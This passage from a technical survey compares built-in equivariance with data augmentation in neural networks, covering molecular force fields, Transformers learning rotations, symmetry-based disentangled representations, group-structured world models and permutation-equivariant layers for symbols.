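*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a small experiment with that rival. The equivariant model averaged an ordinary network's outputs over every rotated copy of the input. With 12 rotations and 400 training examples, it solved the task, while the same kind of network trained on rotated copies never reached the target accuracy. But the equivariant model also processed 12 copies of each test input, and the gap closed entirely when the augmented network did the same and averaged its outputs. The two methods are mathematically equivalent in this case if they share the same network, starting weights and training procedure. The equivalence does not extend to networks with equivariant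 layers, such as group convolutions, because averaging the final output does not make the inner layers equivariant.

### Proteins and rigid bodies

Large models can be trained with enough data and computing power to learn a symmetry that smaller models need built in. AlphaFold 2 had rotational symmetry built in. According to the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), the developers of its successor, AlphaFold 3, wrote that the architecture did not need it and that they left it out for simplicity. They relied on data augmentation instead, as did the developers of several later systems for generating molecules.

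AlphaFold 3 shows that a very good model can do without built-in rotational symmetry, but not whether an equivariant version would have been better, since AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 differ in many other ways. *Zatom-1* (2026), which describes a plain Transformer for generating molecules and crystals, cites a closer comparison in which another plain Transformer, TABASCO, generated drug-like molecules that were valid as often as those from equivariant models.

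In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test of whether built-in symmetry helps across a wide range of training budgets. They simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fell and collided. Each network received the objects' surfaces at two moments and had to predict them at a third. The task is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts, provided the direction of gravity turns with the scene. They compared a standard Transformer with one that had these symmetries built in. Both were already equivariant to the order of their input items, so the comparison concerned only the geometric symmetries.

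In the first experiment, data was practically unlimited and the training budget ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The test loss of both networks followed a power law, proportional to 1/C^γ for a budget C. The exponent γ was 0.268 for the standard network and 0.236 for the equivariant one, a difference within the margin of error. The equivariant network had about half the standard network's loss at every budget. With γ = 0.268, the standard network would need about 13 times the computation to halve its loss.

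That advantage may be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but models with equal counts could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, and their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. Their largest compute budget was also about a millionth of that used for the largest language models of the time.

The second experiment fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. The standard network fell further behind as the number of examples shrank. Augmentation closed this gap when training passed over the same examples thousands of times, because the network then saw each one in thousands of poses. Augmentation made no difference when training used each example only once.

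### Scaling laws for molecular forces

The newest large comparisons concern interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom in place of much slower quantum-mechanical calculations. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same and rotates the forces with it, so the energy is invariant and the forces are equivariant.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. In all four, atoms exchange information with their neighbours, but the networks differ in how they handle rotation.

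| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent γ | Fall in error with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Features include arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation does not change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Features include higher irreps of the rotation group | 0.403 | 60% |

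Because the exponents differ, the gap between the networks widens as the budget grows, whereas Brehmer and colleagues had found a roughly constant ratio. When data was the bottleneck, ten times as much data cut the unconstrained network's error by about half and eSEN's by about 82 percent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking when they measured training time in hours, which answers part of the objection to counting operations.

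They also tried using a penalty and data augmentation to encourage symmetry without building it in. The penalty for breaking the symmetry, computed on five rotated copies of each example, left the exponent unchanged and made training take six times as much compute. When they trained for 100 passes on 1 percent of the data, the unconstrained network overfitted unless they used augmentation. Augmentation let it improve as fast as if every pass had used fresh data, but no faster, so eSEN's lead kept growing.

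The exponents depend on more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, whose features are all invariant, did better than EGNN, whose features include vectors, probably because each of its messages draws on four atoms at once. Raising the highest order of irreps in eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent. Because eSEN is equivariant at both settings, that gain must come from richer geometric features. The experiments therefore support building in symmetry with many irreps more than they support equivariance in general.

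The choice of unconstrained network also matters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary Transformers because training became unstable at larger model sizes. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, got them to work on the same family of data by training them first to predict energies and forces rounded into bins, then to predict the exact values. Their Transformer's only inputs were the atoms' types and coordinates and overall properties such as charge. They fitted a scaling law to models with 5, 30 and 90 million parameters, and it accurately predicted the error of one with 306 million. A model with a billion parameters was competitive with eSEN on energies and forces for the same training compute.

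Kreiman and colleagues also found that the Transformer had learned to weaken the attention between two atoms as the distance r between them grew. In early layers, attention fell off roughly as 1/r², like an electrostatic force, and dropped away at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers of other networks usually cut off interactions by hand. In later layers, it fell off roughly as 1/r, like an electrostatic energy.

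The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Transformer and eSEN were equally accurate at one budget, but they may improve at different rates, so eSEN could still pull ahead at larger budgets. But their equal accuracy shows that the unconstrained network in the table is a poor guide to what unconstrained networks can do in general.

### Accurate models with imperfect symmetry

Later, *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) measured how well unconstrained models of atoms learn the symmetry itself, using an equivariance score. Models with built-in rotational equivariance all scored above 0.98, and most scored 1.000. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which have to learn the symmetry, scored close to zero. MatterSim, which uses invariant descriptions of the atoms, scored 0.90 for its smaller version and 0.82 for its larger one. Scale alone does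 not determine whether a model learns reflection symmetry either. Some models without built-in reflection symmetry learned it almost to machine precision, while others of the same construction did not.

A model with a low score can still predict well. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) describes training PET, an unconstrained Transformer-based network, on a range of properties that turn with the molecule. The compute needed to run PET does not depend on which symmetries the property has, whereas networks based on irreps need more compute for more complicated symmetries. PET's symmetry errors tend to be larger where its predictions are worse, so a user can rotate a molecule, compare the two predictions and distrust the model where they disagree. This check does not work for an exactly equivariant model, since its predictions always agree.

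### Small training sets

Designers often expect built-in symmetry to help most when data is scarce. Gerhartz and colleagues tested this on QM9, a standard collection of small molecules with computed properties. Their method gives each atom its own set of axes. Using one random set for all the atoms instead turns the equivariant network into an ordinary one with data augmentation and changes nothing else, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

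The equivariant and augmented versions were both trained on varying fractions of the data to predict the size of a molecule's dipole moment and an electron energy level. For both properties, the equivariant version's error fell faster as the training set grew, but with little data the augmented version was sometimes more accurate. Such findings are easy to misreport because people use "data-efficient" to mean either that error falls faster with more data or that it is lower at a given training set size.

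Results for turbulence are also mixed. Fluid simulations on a coarse grid miss the smallest eddies, and a neural network can estimate their effect on the rest of the flow. In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), among networks that took input from a neighbourhood of grid points, those with equivariant convolutions beat both the plain and the augmented networks at every dataset size, and their lead grew with more data. Among networks that took input from a single point, the equivariant one, which worked in axes derived from the flow, did worse than the plain and augmented ones at every size.

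In both cases where augmentation did better, the equivariant model got its symmetry by choosing axes from the input. Such a model has to learn to work with axes that change, sometimes abruptly, from one input to the next, which may explain why it starts at a disadvantage. Two cases are too few to be sure, and *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* calls for more side-by-side comparisons.

### How a plain Transformer learns a rotation

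Transformers trained on augmented data have succeeded in chemistry, which suggests that they learn rotations easily. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested which symmetries a Transformer can learn from a limited number of transformed copies. Their tiny network had two blocks, with one attention head each, and about 51,000 parameters. Its input was a point cloud, a set of points in space that outlines an object.

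They used two datasets. The first, ModelNet10, contains objects that the network has to sort into ten categories. Stretching or shearing such an object could make its label wrong, so poor results on those transformations would be hard to interpret. They therefore made a second dataset of five shapes: a sphere, a ring, a double ring, two separate spheres and two linked rings. Stretching and shearing don't change the properties that distinguish these shapes, such as the number of holes.

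The Transformer learned angle-preserving transformations (rotations, reflections, shifts, uniform changes of size and their combinations) from few transformed copies. Transformations that change angles, such as stretches and shears, needed many more copies and still gave worse results. On ModelNet10, shifts and changes of size were easiest, rotations needed more copies, and combinations were harder still. A 3D rotation is described by three numbers and a combined rotation and shift by six, so the same number of random copies covers the possible combinations more thinly.

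Santos-Escriche and colleagues also tested the Transformer on larger transformations than those in training. They trained it on rotations of less than 90 degrees and tested it on rotations of 90 to 180 degrees, and they split shifts and sizes similarly. The Transformer stayed largely invariant. On rotations, it was nearly as accurate as PointNet, an older network with modules that align its input. The accuracy of DeepSets, a simpler network, fell almost to the level of random guessing on larger shifts. On QM9, the Transformer also extrapolated well to larger rotations and sizes, but less well to larger shifts.

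Attention explains much of this. For two points xᵢ and xⱼ, written as rows of numbers, the network computes the score xᵢBxⱼᵀ, where B is a learned matrix. It then turns each point's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to average information from the other points. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is a multiple of the dot product, which depends only on the points' lengths and the angle between them, so rotating both points together doesn't change it. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have dot product 1, and a quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), which also have dot product 1.

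Stretching changes the scores unevenly. Doubling the first coordinate turns the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (2, 0) and (2, 1), and their dot product rises from 1 to 4. The points (0, 1) and (1, 1) become (0, 1) and (2, 1), and their dot product stays at 1. The weights therefore shift between points, and the network has to compensate.

B need not be exactly a multiple of the identity, because the attention weights depend only on the differences among one point's scores and stay the same under rotation as long as those differences do. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained the Transformer on 16 rotated copies of each object and found that its attention weights for new objects barely changed when those objects were rotated.

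Shifts need another mechanism, since they change dot products. In the networks trained on shifts, every point in an object attended to the same single point, which served as a landmark. The output of the attention step pointed against the original values, as it would if the network were subtracting the landmark's position. Subtraction removes the effect of a shift. Points at 2, 5 and 9 on a line are at 0, 3 and 7 when measured from the first, and still are if all three move by 10. Removing the connection that carries the original values past the attention step left the network unable to be both accurate and invariant. For changes of size, the invariance comes mainly from a standard normalisation step, which rescales each point's activations.

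The same components can also produce equivariant outputs. In a further test, the Transformer predicted the direction an object's surface faces at each point, which should rotate with the object. Attention is equivariant if its weights do not change under rotation and the value matrix, which prepares the information for the weighted sum, commutes with every rotation. By Schur's lemma, a matrix acting on points in space meets the second condition only if it is a multiple of the identity. The trained matrix was not a multiple of the identity, but the dot products among the values it produced for test objects hardly changed under rotation. The network had learned to be nearly equivariant on the kind of object it had seen, although its parameters do not guarantee equivariance for every input.

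Rotations, shifts and changes of size are among the most common symmetries in science. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that this match partly explains why Transformers trained with data augmentation have done so well in scientific applications. They used small networks and have not yet intervened on the mechanisms to show that the predictions depend on them.

### Measuring symmetry layer by layer

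A network can give the same output for an object in different orientations whether its internal layers keep the orientation or discard it. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) introduces two scores that distinguish these cases in image networks. The method records a layer's activations for a set of images and for transformed versions of the same images, reduces both sets to their main spatial patterns, and pairs the patterns across the two sets using canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method.

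The equivariance score is the average correlation between the paired patterns. It is high if a linear map can recover one set of activations from the other, which means the layer has kept the spatial information even if it has moved it. The invariance score also requires the paired patterns to be the same ones. Lin and colleagues checked both scores on cases with known answers. Unchanged activations scored close to 1 on both, and random activations scored close to 0. Shifted, rotated or resized activations still scored above 0.85 on equivariance, but their invariance scores dropped sharply.

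This property is looser than strict equivariance, because the score does not measure whether the linear maps combine as the transformations do, as a group representation requires.

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, to classify small photographs and measured its response to rotations of up to 15 degrees, combined with slight shifts and changes of size. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to about 0.34 in the deepest layer. This pattern settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. Higgins and colleagues recommend roughly this pattern, keeping most of the information in early layers and discarding it in later ones, although ResNet-18 was not designed to handle rotation.

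Augmentation raised both equivariance and invariance. In one comparison, equivariance in the deeper layers was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it, while invariance in the deepest layer was 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without it. Training on transformed images therefore teaches a network to ignore the transformation and also to preserve more information about it. The training task matters too. In networks that label every pixel, which requires information about location, equivariance tended to recover in the later layers.

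### Gains within a known symmetry

All these gains came within a symmetry that people had specified beforehand. The Transformer that handled rotations beyond 90 degrees extrapolated only within the group of transformations its trainers had chosen. Nothing in its training on objects would lead it to treat an object as the same after any change other than rotation.

Suppose a network is equivariant to shifts of the calendar and must find the month three months after a given one. One example, January to April, determines the answer for all twelve months. It does not help the network find the note three semitones above C, because the network has no information about how a shift of the calendar acts on notes. If a designer matched the two cycles, the example would also determine the answer for all twelve notes, but the designer, not the network, would have recognised that the cycles are alike.

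## Learning a symmetry inside the internal representation

The designers of the networks described so far knew how each transformation acts on the input, such as where a quarter turn moves each pixel. But when a mug turns on a table, its handle may come into view from behind, and no fixed rule computes the new pixels from the old ones alone. The turn is still simple, since one angle describes it. A network could capture that simplicity by learning an internal representation in which turning the mug corresponds to multiplying by a matrix.

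### A definition based on transformations

Researchers had long wanted disentangled representations to give each "factor of variation" in the data its own part, without agreeing on what counts as a factor. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed starting from transformations. Suppose the world is in some state w, a camera turns w into an image, and an encoder network turns the image into an internal representation f(w). A symmetry group G acts on the states and splits into factors G₁, G₂ and so on. Every transformation is then a unique combination of one transformation from each factor, and transformations from different factors give the same result in either order. The internal representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

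- G also acts on the internal representations;
- f is equivariant;
- the internal space splits into matching parts Z₁, Z₂ and so on, and each factor Gᵢ changes only Zᵢ.

If every transformation also acts on the internal space as a matrix, the internal representation is linearly disentangled.

Take an object that can stand at any of four places around a loop and have any of four hues around a colour wheel. One factor of the group moves the object and the other changes its hue. If x is the place and c the hue, each numbered from 0 to 3, a suitable encoder gives

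f(x, c) = (cos 90°x, sin 90°x, cos 90°c, sin 90°c).

Moving the object j places and shifting its hue by k steps multiplies this vector by a matrix made of two rotations, with angles α = 90°j and β = 90°k:

```
cos α  −sin α    0       0
sin α   cos α    0       0
  0       0    cos β  −sin β
  0       0    sin β   cos β
```

An object at place 1 with hue 0 has the internal representation (0, 1, 1, 0), where the first pair encodes position and the second encodes hue. Moving the object one place and shifting its hue one step turns the first pair into (−1, 0) and the second into (0, 1). The result, (−1, 0, 0, 1), is f(2, 1). The matrix that makes this change is block-diagonal, meaning its entries outside the blocks are zero, so it transforms the position pair and the hue pair separately.

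Each loop needs two numbers to record the place. If there were only one, each step would multiply it by some constant a, and four steps would have to restore it, so a⁴ = 1. The only real solutions are 1 and −1, so one number could at most distinguish odd places from even ones.

Equivariance alone does not separate the factors. A code with sixteen units, one for each combination of position and hue, is equivariant because every transformation moves the single 1 to another unit. But no change of basis splits this code into a position part and a hue part. The definition also allows the parts to be spread over many units, so an internal representation can satisfy it even if every unit responds to both position and hue.

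Some groups do not split. Rotations in space, for example, do not separate into turns about three axes, because turning a book about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order. All rotations therefore share one part of the representation, which can still be separate from the part for hue.

Other groups can be split in more than one way. For example, the sixteen transformations of the object also split into a factor that moves it and changes its hue at the same time, and a factor that only changes its hue. Mathematically, this split is as good as the original one. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a "natural" split and leave finding it to later work.

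### Why still images are not enough

*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that a network cannot learn how the symmetries act from still photographs alone, even if they show the object in every place and hue. The network also needs to see one photograph change into another. In the paper's example, an object has three hues. In one world, the colour-changing action takes red to green, green to blue and blue to red. In another, it takes red to blue, blue to green and green to red. Both worlds produce the same photographs, but an encoder and a set of matrices that predict correctly in one world make wrong predictions in the other. With six hues, the action could cycle through them in 120 different orders.

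Training on transitions solves this problem. A transition consists of an image, an action and the image that follows, so a single example of red turning green rules out the second world. The agent does not have to plan or pursue a goal, but the data must include the action taken between images.

Networks trained on still images can nevertheless appear to find the right structure. The usual choice is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image to a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them, while a penalty limits how much information the numbers carry. Higgins and colleagues trained one on images of an object on a wraparound grid, and it used one number each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. This probably worked because images of neighbouring positions look alike, which may not be true in other environments. However, the network did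 not represent each range as a loop. It placed the two ends far apart, although a single step joins them.

Later measurements confirmed that this is typical. Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, found that standard variational autoencoders do not generally contain linearly disentangled representations. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, built a measure of linear disentanglement. They take images related by known transformations, undo each transformation in the internal space, and check how widely the points scatter. If the encoder is perfectly equivariant, the points all coincide. Most of the common methods did badly, while methods given labels for a limited number of transformations did much better. Their own method requires the designer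 to know the symmetry group in advance.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also built a network that learns from transitions. They gave each of the moves left, right, up and down its own matrix, and trained the matrix to turn the internal representation of one image into that of the next. The learned matrices came very close to the ideal rotations, with a mean squared difference of about 10⁻⁴. But the researchers had set all entries outside two blocks to zero, one block for horizontal position and one for vertical. When they left every entry free, the matrices still described the moves correctly but mixed the two positions together, so the separation had come from the constraint and not from learning on transitions.

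Disentangled representations had a small practical benefit. The researchers tested how well a simple classifier could identify a move from the internal representations before and after it. Disentangled representations helped when data or the classifier's capacity was limited, but with enough of both, the classifier reached almost perfect accuracy with every kind of internal representation.

### The Homomorphism Autoencoder

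*Homomorphism Autoencoder* (Keurti, Pan and colleagues, 2023) needed less prior knowledge. Nothing in the network specifies the group or the effect of any action. In the main experiment, a heart moves around a small image and reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge. A fixed random network scrambles each shift into a list of 50 numbers, so the action signal does not show which part means sideways and which means upwards.

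Each training example contains three images, o₁, o₂ and o₃, and the signals g₁ and g₂ for the actions between them.

1. An encoder h turns the first image into an internal representation h(o₁) with eight numbers.
2. A second network turns the signal g₁ into an 8×8 matrix A. The program then computes the matrix exponential ρ(g₁) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, and does the same for g₂.
3. Matrix multiplication predicts the later internal representations: ρ(g₁)h(o₁) for the second image and ρ(g₂)ρ(g₁)h(o₁) for the third.
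4. The program compares these predictions with h(o₂) and h(o₃). The difference is the prediction loss.
5. A decoder turns h(o₁) and both predictions into images, and the program compares them with the images the agent saw. The difference is the reconstruction loss.

Training reduces both losses by adjusting all three networks together.

The exponential in step 2 suits transformations that can be undone, because exp(A) always has an inverse, exp(−A). For example, if A has rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0), exp(A) is a rotation by θ. Without step 5, the network could predict perfectly by giving every image the same internal representation and every action the identity matrix. Predicting two steps ahead trains the matrices to multiply the way the actions combine, as a group representation requires. Keurti and colleagues prove that a network that minimises both losses over two steps learns a nontrivial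 group representation and an encoder equivariant to it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each image fully determines the state of the world.

To separate the factors, they add a penalty that favours block-diagonal matrices. The trained network used four of its eight dimensions for the moving heart. Horizontal shifts rotated one pair of numbers and vertical shifts rotated another, as in the object example above, although they had not set the number or size of the blocks beforehand.

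When the images showed a heart, a square or an ellipse, the same matrices moved all three shapes, and the remaining dimensions encoded which shape it was. No action turns one shape into another, so the internal representations formed three separate surfaces, one for each shape. The network learned to separate shape from position without labels for either.

Keurti and colleagues then trained the network on two-step sequences and tested it on sequences of 128 steps. Its reconstruction error was much lower than that of a network that predicted the next internal representation with no group structure. Their network thus transferred to longer sequences, but all of the actions came from a group it had trained on.

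Another experiment used images of a toy rabbit turning in space. Although rotations do not split into factors, the matrices became block-diagonal, with blocks of size 3 and 5, which are irreducible representations of the rotation group. A single block of size 3 could not record the rabbit's full orientation, because it rotates an arrow, which does not change when it turns about its own axis. Training included only turns of up to about 29 degrees around each axis, but following the learned directions further produced complete turns.

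In *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem with arrows by storing the rotation itself. One part of their internal representation is a group element that records the object's pose, and another is invariant and records which object it is. Training needs pairs of images and the transformation between them, and the designer has to know the group.

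### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent can also eat an apple, and no action brings the apple back. The matrices of the Homomorphism Autoencoder cannot represent this exactly. Eating leads to the same state whether or not the apple was there, so the matrix for eating would have to send two different internal representations to the same one, which no invertible matrix can do. A single number could represent the apple, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and eating would multiply it by 0. But 0 has no inverse, so the actions would no longer form a group.

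Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, work out what replaces the group in such cases. Their first example is a two-by-two grid that wraps around at the edges, where an agent can move up, down, left or right. Moving up twice brings the agent back to where it started, so up has the same effect as down. There are only four distinct transformations: staying put, changing row, changing column, and changing both.

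They then add a wall between the two cells of the top row on one side, and a move into the wall leaves the agent where it is. Moving right from the top left cell now does nothing, while moving right from the top right cell wraps around to the top left. The agent ends up in the top left cell in both cases, so no single later action can restore both starting points. The number of distinct transformations rises from 4 to 26. They still combine, and doing nothing is still one of them, so they form what mathematicians call a monoid, but some have no inverse.

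Dean and colleagues extend both equivariance and disentanglement to such systems by requiring the encoder to preserve how the actions combine, whether or not they can be undone. Their work is theoretical, and they train no network. But walls are common, and this example shows how easily one can stop an environment's actions from forming a group.

### Does disentanglement help with new combinations?

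Researchers wanted disentangled representations partly because they might allow a network to recombine what it has learned. A person who has seen blue squares and red circles can recognise a red square. A network with separate parts for shape and colour might do the same.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this idea directly. They used two collections of artificial images. One shows flat shapes that vary in shape, size, orientation and horizontal and vertical position, and the other shows coloured objects in a room. They trained several kinds of variational autoencoder, with varying degrees of disentanglement, to reconstruct the images, but left some images out of training. There were three tests:

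- The easiest left out one small combination of all the factors, such as ellipses of a certain size and orientation in the bottom right corner.
- A harder one left out a whole range of combinations, such as every square in the right half of the image. The networks still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- The hardest left out everything in the right half, so the networks had to extrapolate to positions they had never seen.

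All the networks passed the easiest test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled they were. When asked for a square on the right, the less disentangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder on the true values of the factors, which are perfectly disentangled by construction. It also failed to draw the missing combinations.

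Reconstruction might not put enough pressure on a network to recombine factors, so they tried a task that requires it. The network received two images and an instruction, such as "shape", and had to change only that property of the first image to match the second. Training on this task produced highly disentangled representations. The table shows reconstruction error (lower is better) and a disentanglement score (maximum 1).

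| Images left out of training | Disentanglement | Error, training images | Error, left-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Everything beyond a certain value | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

Separating shape from position in the internal representation was probably not enough because it does not make the decoder equivariant to shifts. A square on the right is a shifted copy of a square on the left, so an encoder and decoder that were both exactly equivariant would have reproduced it. The decoder is an ordinary network that turns numbers into pixels, and it was never trained to draw an image for "square" and "right" together.

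*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports more encouraging results for networks whose training images never combined a large object with a small viewing angle. The encoder placed the missing combinations correctly in the internal space, and the decoder could draw them. Tonnaer later took networks trained with equivariance as a learning signal and tested them on unseen combinations. They generalised poorly overall, although the encoders often handled new combinations fairly well and it was the decoders that drew them badly. A task that needs only the internal representation might therefore transfer better than one that needs a new image. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) concludes that the early successes of disentanglement were not robust and did not extend to harder kinds of generalisation.

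### World models since 2025

Recent research has moved from reconstructing still images to world models, networks that predict the result of an action. In *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*, Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues (2025) make the internal space a loop, or a product of loops, and let the network learn how far each action moves along it. In a corridor of seven cells whose ends join, the learned step was one seventh of a full circle. They report better predictions for transitions missing from the training data and better performance on tasks with rewards, including in a first-person 3D game. But the researchers chose the loops and, where the environment also had features without symmetry, specified which coordinates each action could change.

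Small experiments run on a laptop show most clearly how much transfer an exact symmetry can provide. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) uses an equivariant encoder and predictor, with a group that acts on the internal space by rotation matrices. Rotating the scene multiplies both the predicted and the actual next internal representation by the same matrix. This preserves the length of their difference, so the prediction error must be the same in every orientation, whatever the weights.

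Wang trained the models on a limited range of orientations and tested them on the rest. The equivariant model's error did not change, while the error of a larger, unconstrained model rose by a factor of about 13 in two dimensions and 17 in three. When the unconstrained model trained on rotated copies covering the whole group, the factor fell to between 1.06 and 1.46, so data augmentation recovered most of the benefit. Within the training range, the equivariant model had no advantage. In three dimensions its error was about 0.43 both there and in the new orientations, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing changes. As Wang broke more of the simulated world's symmetry, the equivariant model's error in new orientations grew, but it stayed below the unconstrained model's even when more than half of the symmetry was gone.

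These experiments used rotations whose action on the input is known. Other researchers have tried to teach networks the rules of a group when the action itself must be learned. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) trains video-prediction networks to satisfy three conditions in their internal representation: zero motion should leave it unchanged, a motion followed by its reverse should return it to its starting state, and dividing the same motion into different steps should give the same result. Existing video collections do not contain matched examples of these cases, so the method constructs them from ordinary recordings.

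*MIRROR* (2026) deals with recorded robot data for which the designer knows the symmetry group but not how it acts on the camera images and the robot's actions. The method looks for paired changes to observations and actions that preserve the overall distribution of transitions and rewards. This does not ensure that the changes combine as a group should, so the method also penalizes violations of the identity, composition and inverse rules. These penalties are needed even if the group acts exactly, by matrices, on the internal space, because errors in the encoder and decoder can break the rules when mapping into and out of that space.

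## Treating symbols as interchangeable: networks with the symmetry built in

Swapping red and green in a coloured grid turns every red cell green and every green cell red, and changes nothing else. A turning mug is different, because no fixed rule computes its next camera image from the last one. Since a designer knows exactly how swapping symbols acts, they can build this symmetry into the layers. The network should then be able to apply what it learned about some symbols to symbols that never appeared in its training.

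### Unseen words in a familiar pattern

The sequences "ga ti ga" and "li na li" both have the pattern ABA, while "ga ti ti" has the pattern ABB. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants sequences with one of these patterns, then played them new words in both patterns. The infants showed more interest in the unfamiliar pattern, so they had learned something that did not depend on particular words. A neural network that the researchers trained on the same sequences did not generalise in this way.

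The network failed because each word had its own input unit, which was 1 when the word occurred and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights from an input unit only when that unit is active, so if "wo" never occurs in training, the weights from its unit keep their random starting values.

The remedy in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) is to use the same weights for every word. The input is a table with a row for each of twelve words and a column for each of the three places in the sequence. The network applies the same two filters to every row, one for the pattern ABA and one for ABB, and then takes each filter's highest score over all the rows. For example, the ABA filter could have the weights (1, 0, 1) and the ABB filter the weights (0, 1, 1).

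| Sequence | Row for "wo" | Row for "fe" | Highest ABA score | Highest ABB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wo fe wo | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| wo fe fe | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

Replacing "wo" and "fe" with two other words reorders the rows of the table, so the highest scores stay the same. A network that classifies "ga ti ga" correctly must therefore also classify "wo fe wo" correctly.

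Mitchell and Bowers trained this network on 32 sequences and tested it on four made entirely from new words, repeating the experiment with 100 random sets of starting weights. It classified every test sequence correctly. The same network without shared weights also learned the training sequences perfectly but got 45 percent of the test sequences right, about what guessing would give.

The perfect score follows from the network's design, so the experiment is best read as a proof that neural networks can generalise to inputs that share no features with the training data. Mitchell and Bowers chose the symmetry after analysing the task themselves. Their network cannot learn a rule that depends on a particular word, such as "ABA, unless the first word is ga".

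In another task, based on position, a network had to copy five-digit binary numbers after training only on even ones, which all end in 0. An ordinary network copied 12 percent of the odd numbers correctly, while one that used the same weights at every position copied all of them.

### The linear layer that renaming allows

The pattern network computes each word's score from that word's row alone. A more general linear layer can also combine information from different symbols, but there is only one way to do so that respects renaming symmetry.

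Suppose a layer takes in one number for each of n symbols and puts out one number for each. Its weight matrix W must satisfy WP = PW for every matrix P that permutes the symbols. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that connects symbol j to symbol i, and it has to stay the same when the symbols change names. Some renaming takes any symbol to any other, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. Some renaming also takes any pair of different symbols to any other such pair, so all the remaining entries must be equal. With four symbols, the matrix looks like this:

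```
a  b  b  b
b  a  b  b
b  b  a  b
b  b  b  a
```

If we write λ for a − b and γ for b, the output for symbol i is

yᵢ = λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

The layer has two free weights, λ, which multiplies each symbol's own input, and γ, which multiplies the sum of all the inputs. For example, the input (5, 1, 4, 2) sums to 12, so with λ = 1 and γ = −¼ the layer subtracts 3 from each number and gives (2, −2, 1, −1). Swapping the first two inputs swaps the first two outputs.

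The ring of four sensors allowed four free weights because its only symmetries were shifts. Permutations include the shifts and many other transformations, so the matrix is still circulant, but three of its four weights must now be equal, which leaves two free weights. Schur's lemma also gives two. Every input is the sum of a constant vector and a vector whose entries add up to zero. The constant vectors and the zero-sum vectors carry different irreps, and the layer multiplies the first by λ + nγ and the second by λ.

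The symmetric layer has two weights, λ and γ, for any number of symbols n. An unrestricted layer needs 81 weights for nine symbols and 256 for sixteen, so one trained on nine symbols cannot be run on sixteen. If the symmetric layer uses the average instead of the sum, its outputs also stay on a similar scale when the number of symbols changes. Practical networks store many features for each symbol, so λ and γ become matrices that mix those features.

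The layer treats all the other symbols alike, because only their total affects the result. Attention over symbols, rather than over positions in a text, is more flexible because each symbol can give some symbols more weight than others, depending on their features. Attention is equivariant to reordering its items, so it also respects renaming.

### Commands and vocabularies

Language researchers applied the idea to SCAN, a set of artificial commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump twice" becomes two jumps. In one test, the training commands use "jump" only on its own, while other verbs also appear in longer commands. The network then has to translate longer commands with "jump". People find this trivial, but the standard networks of the time failed.

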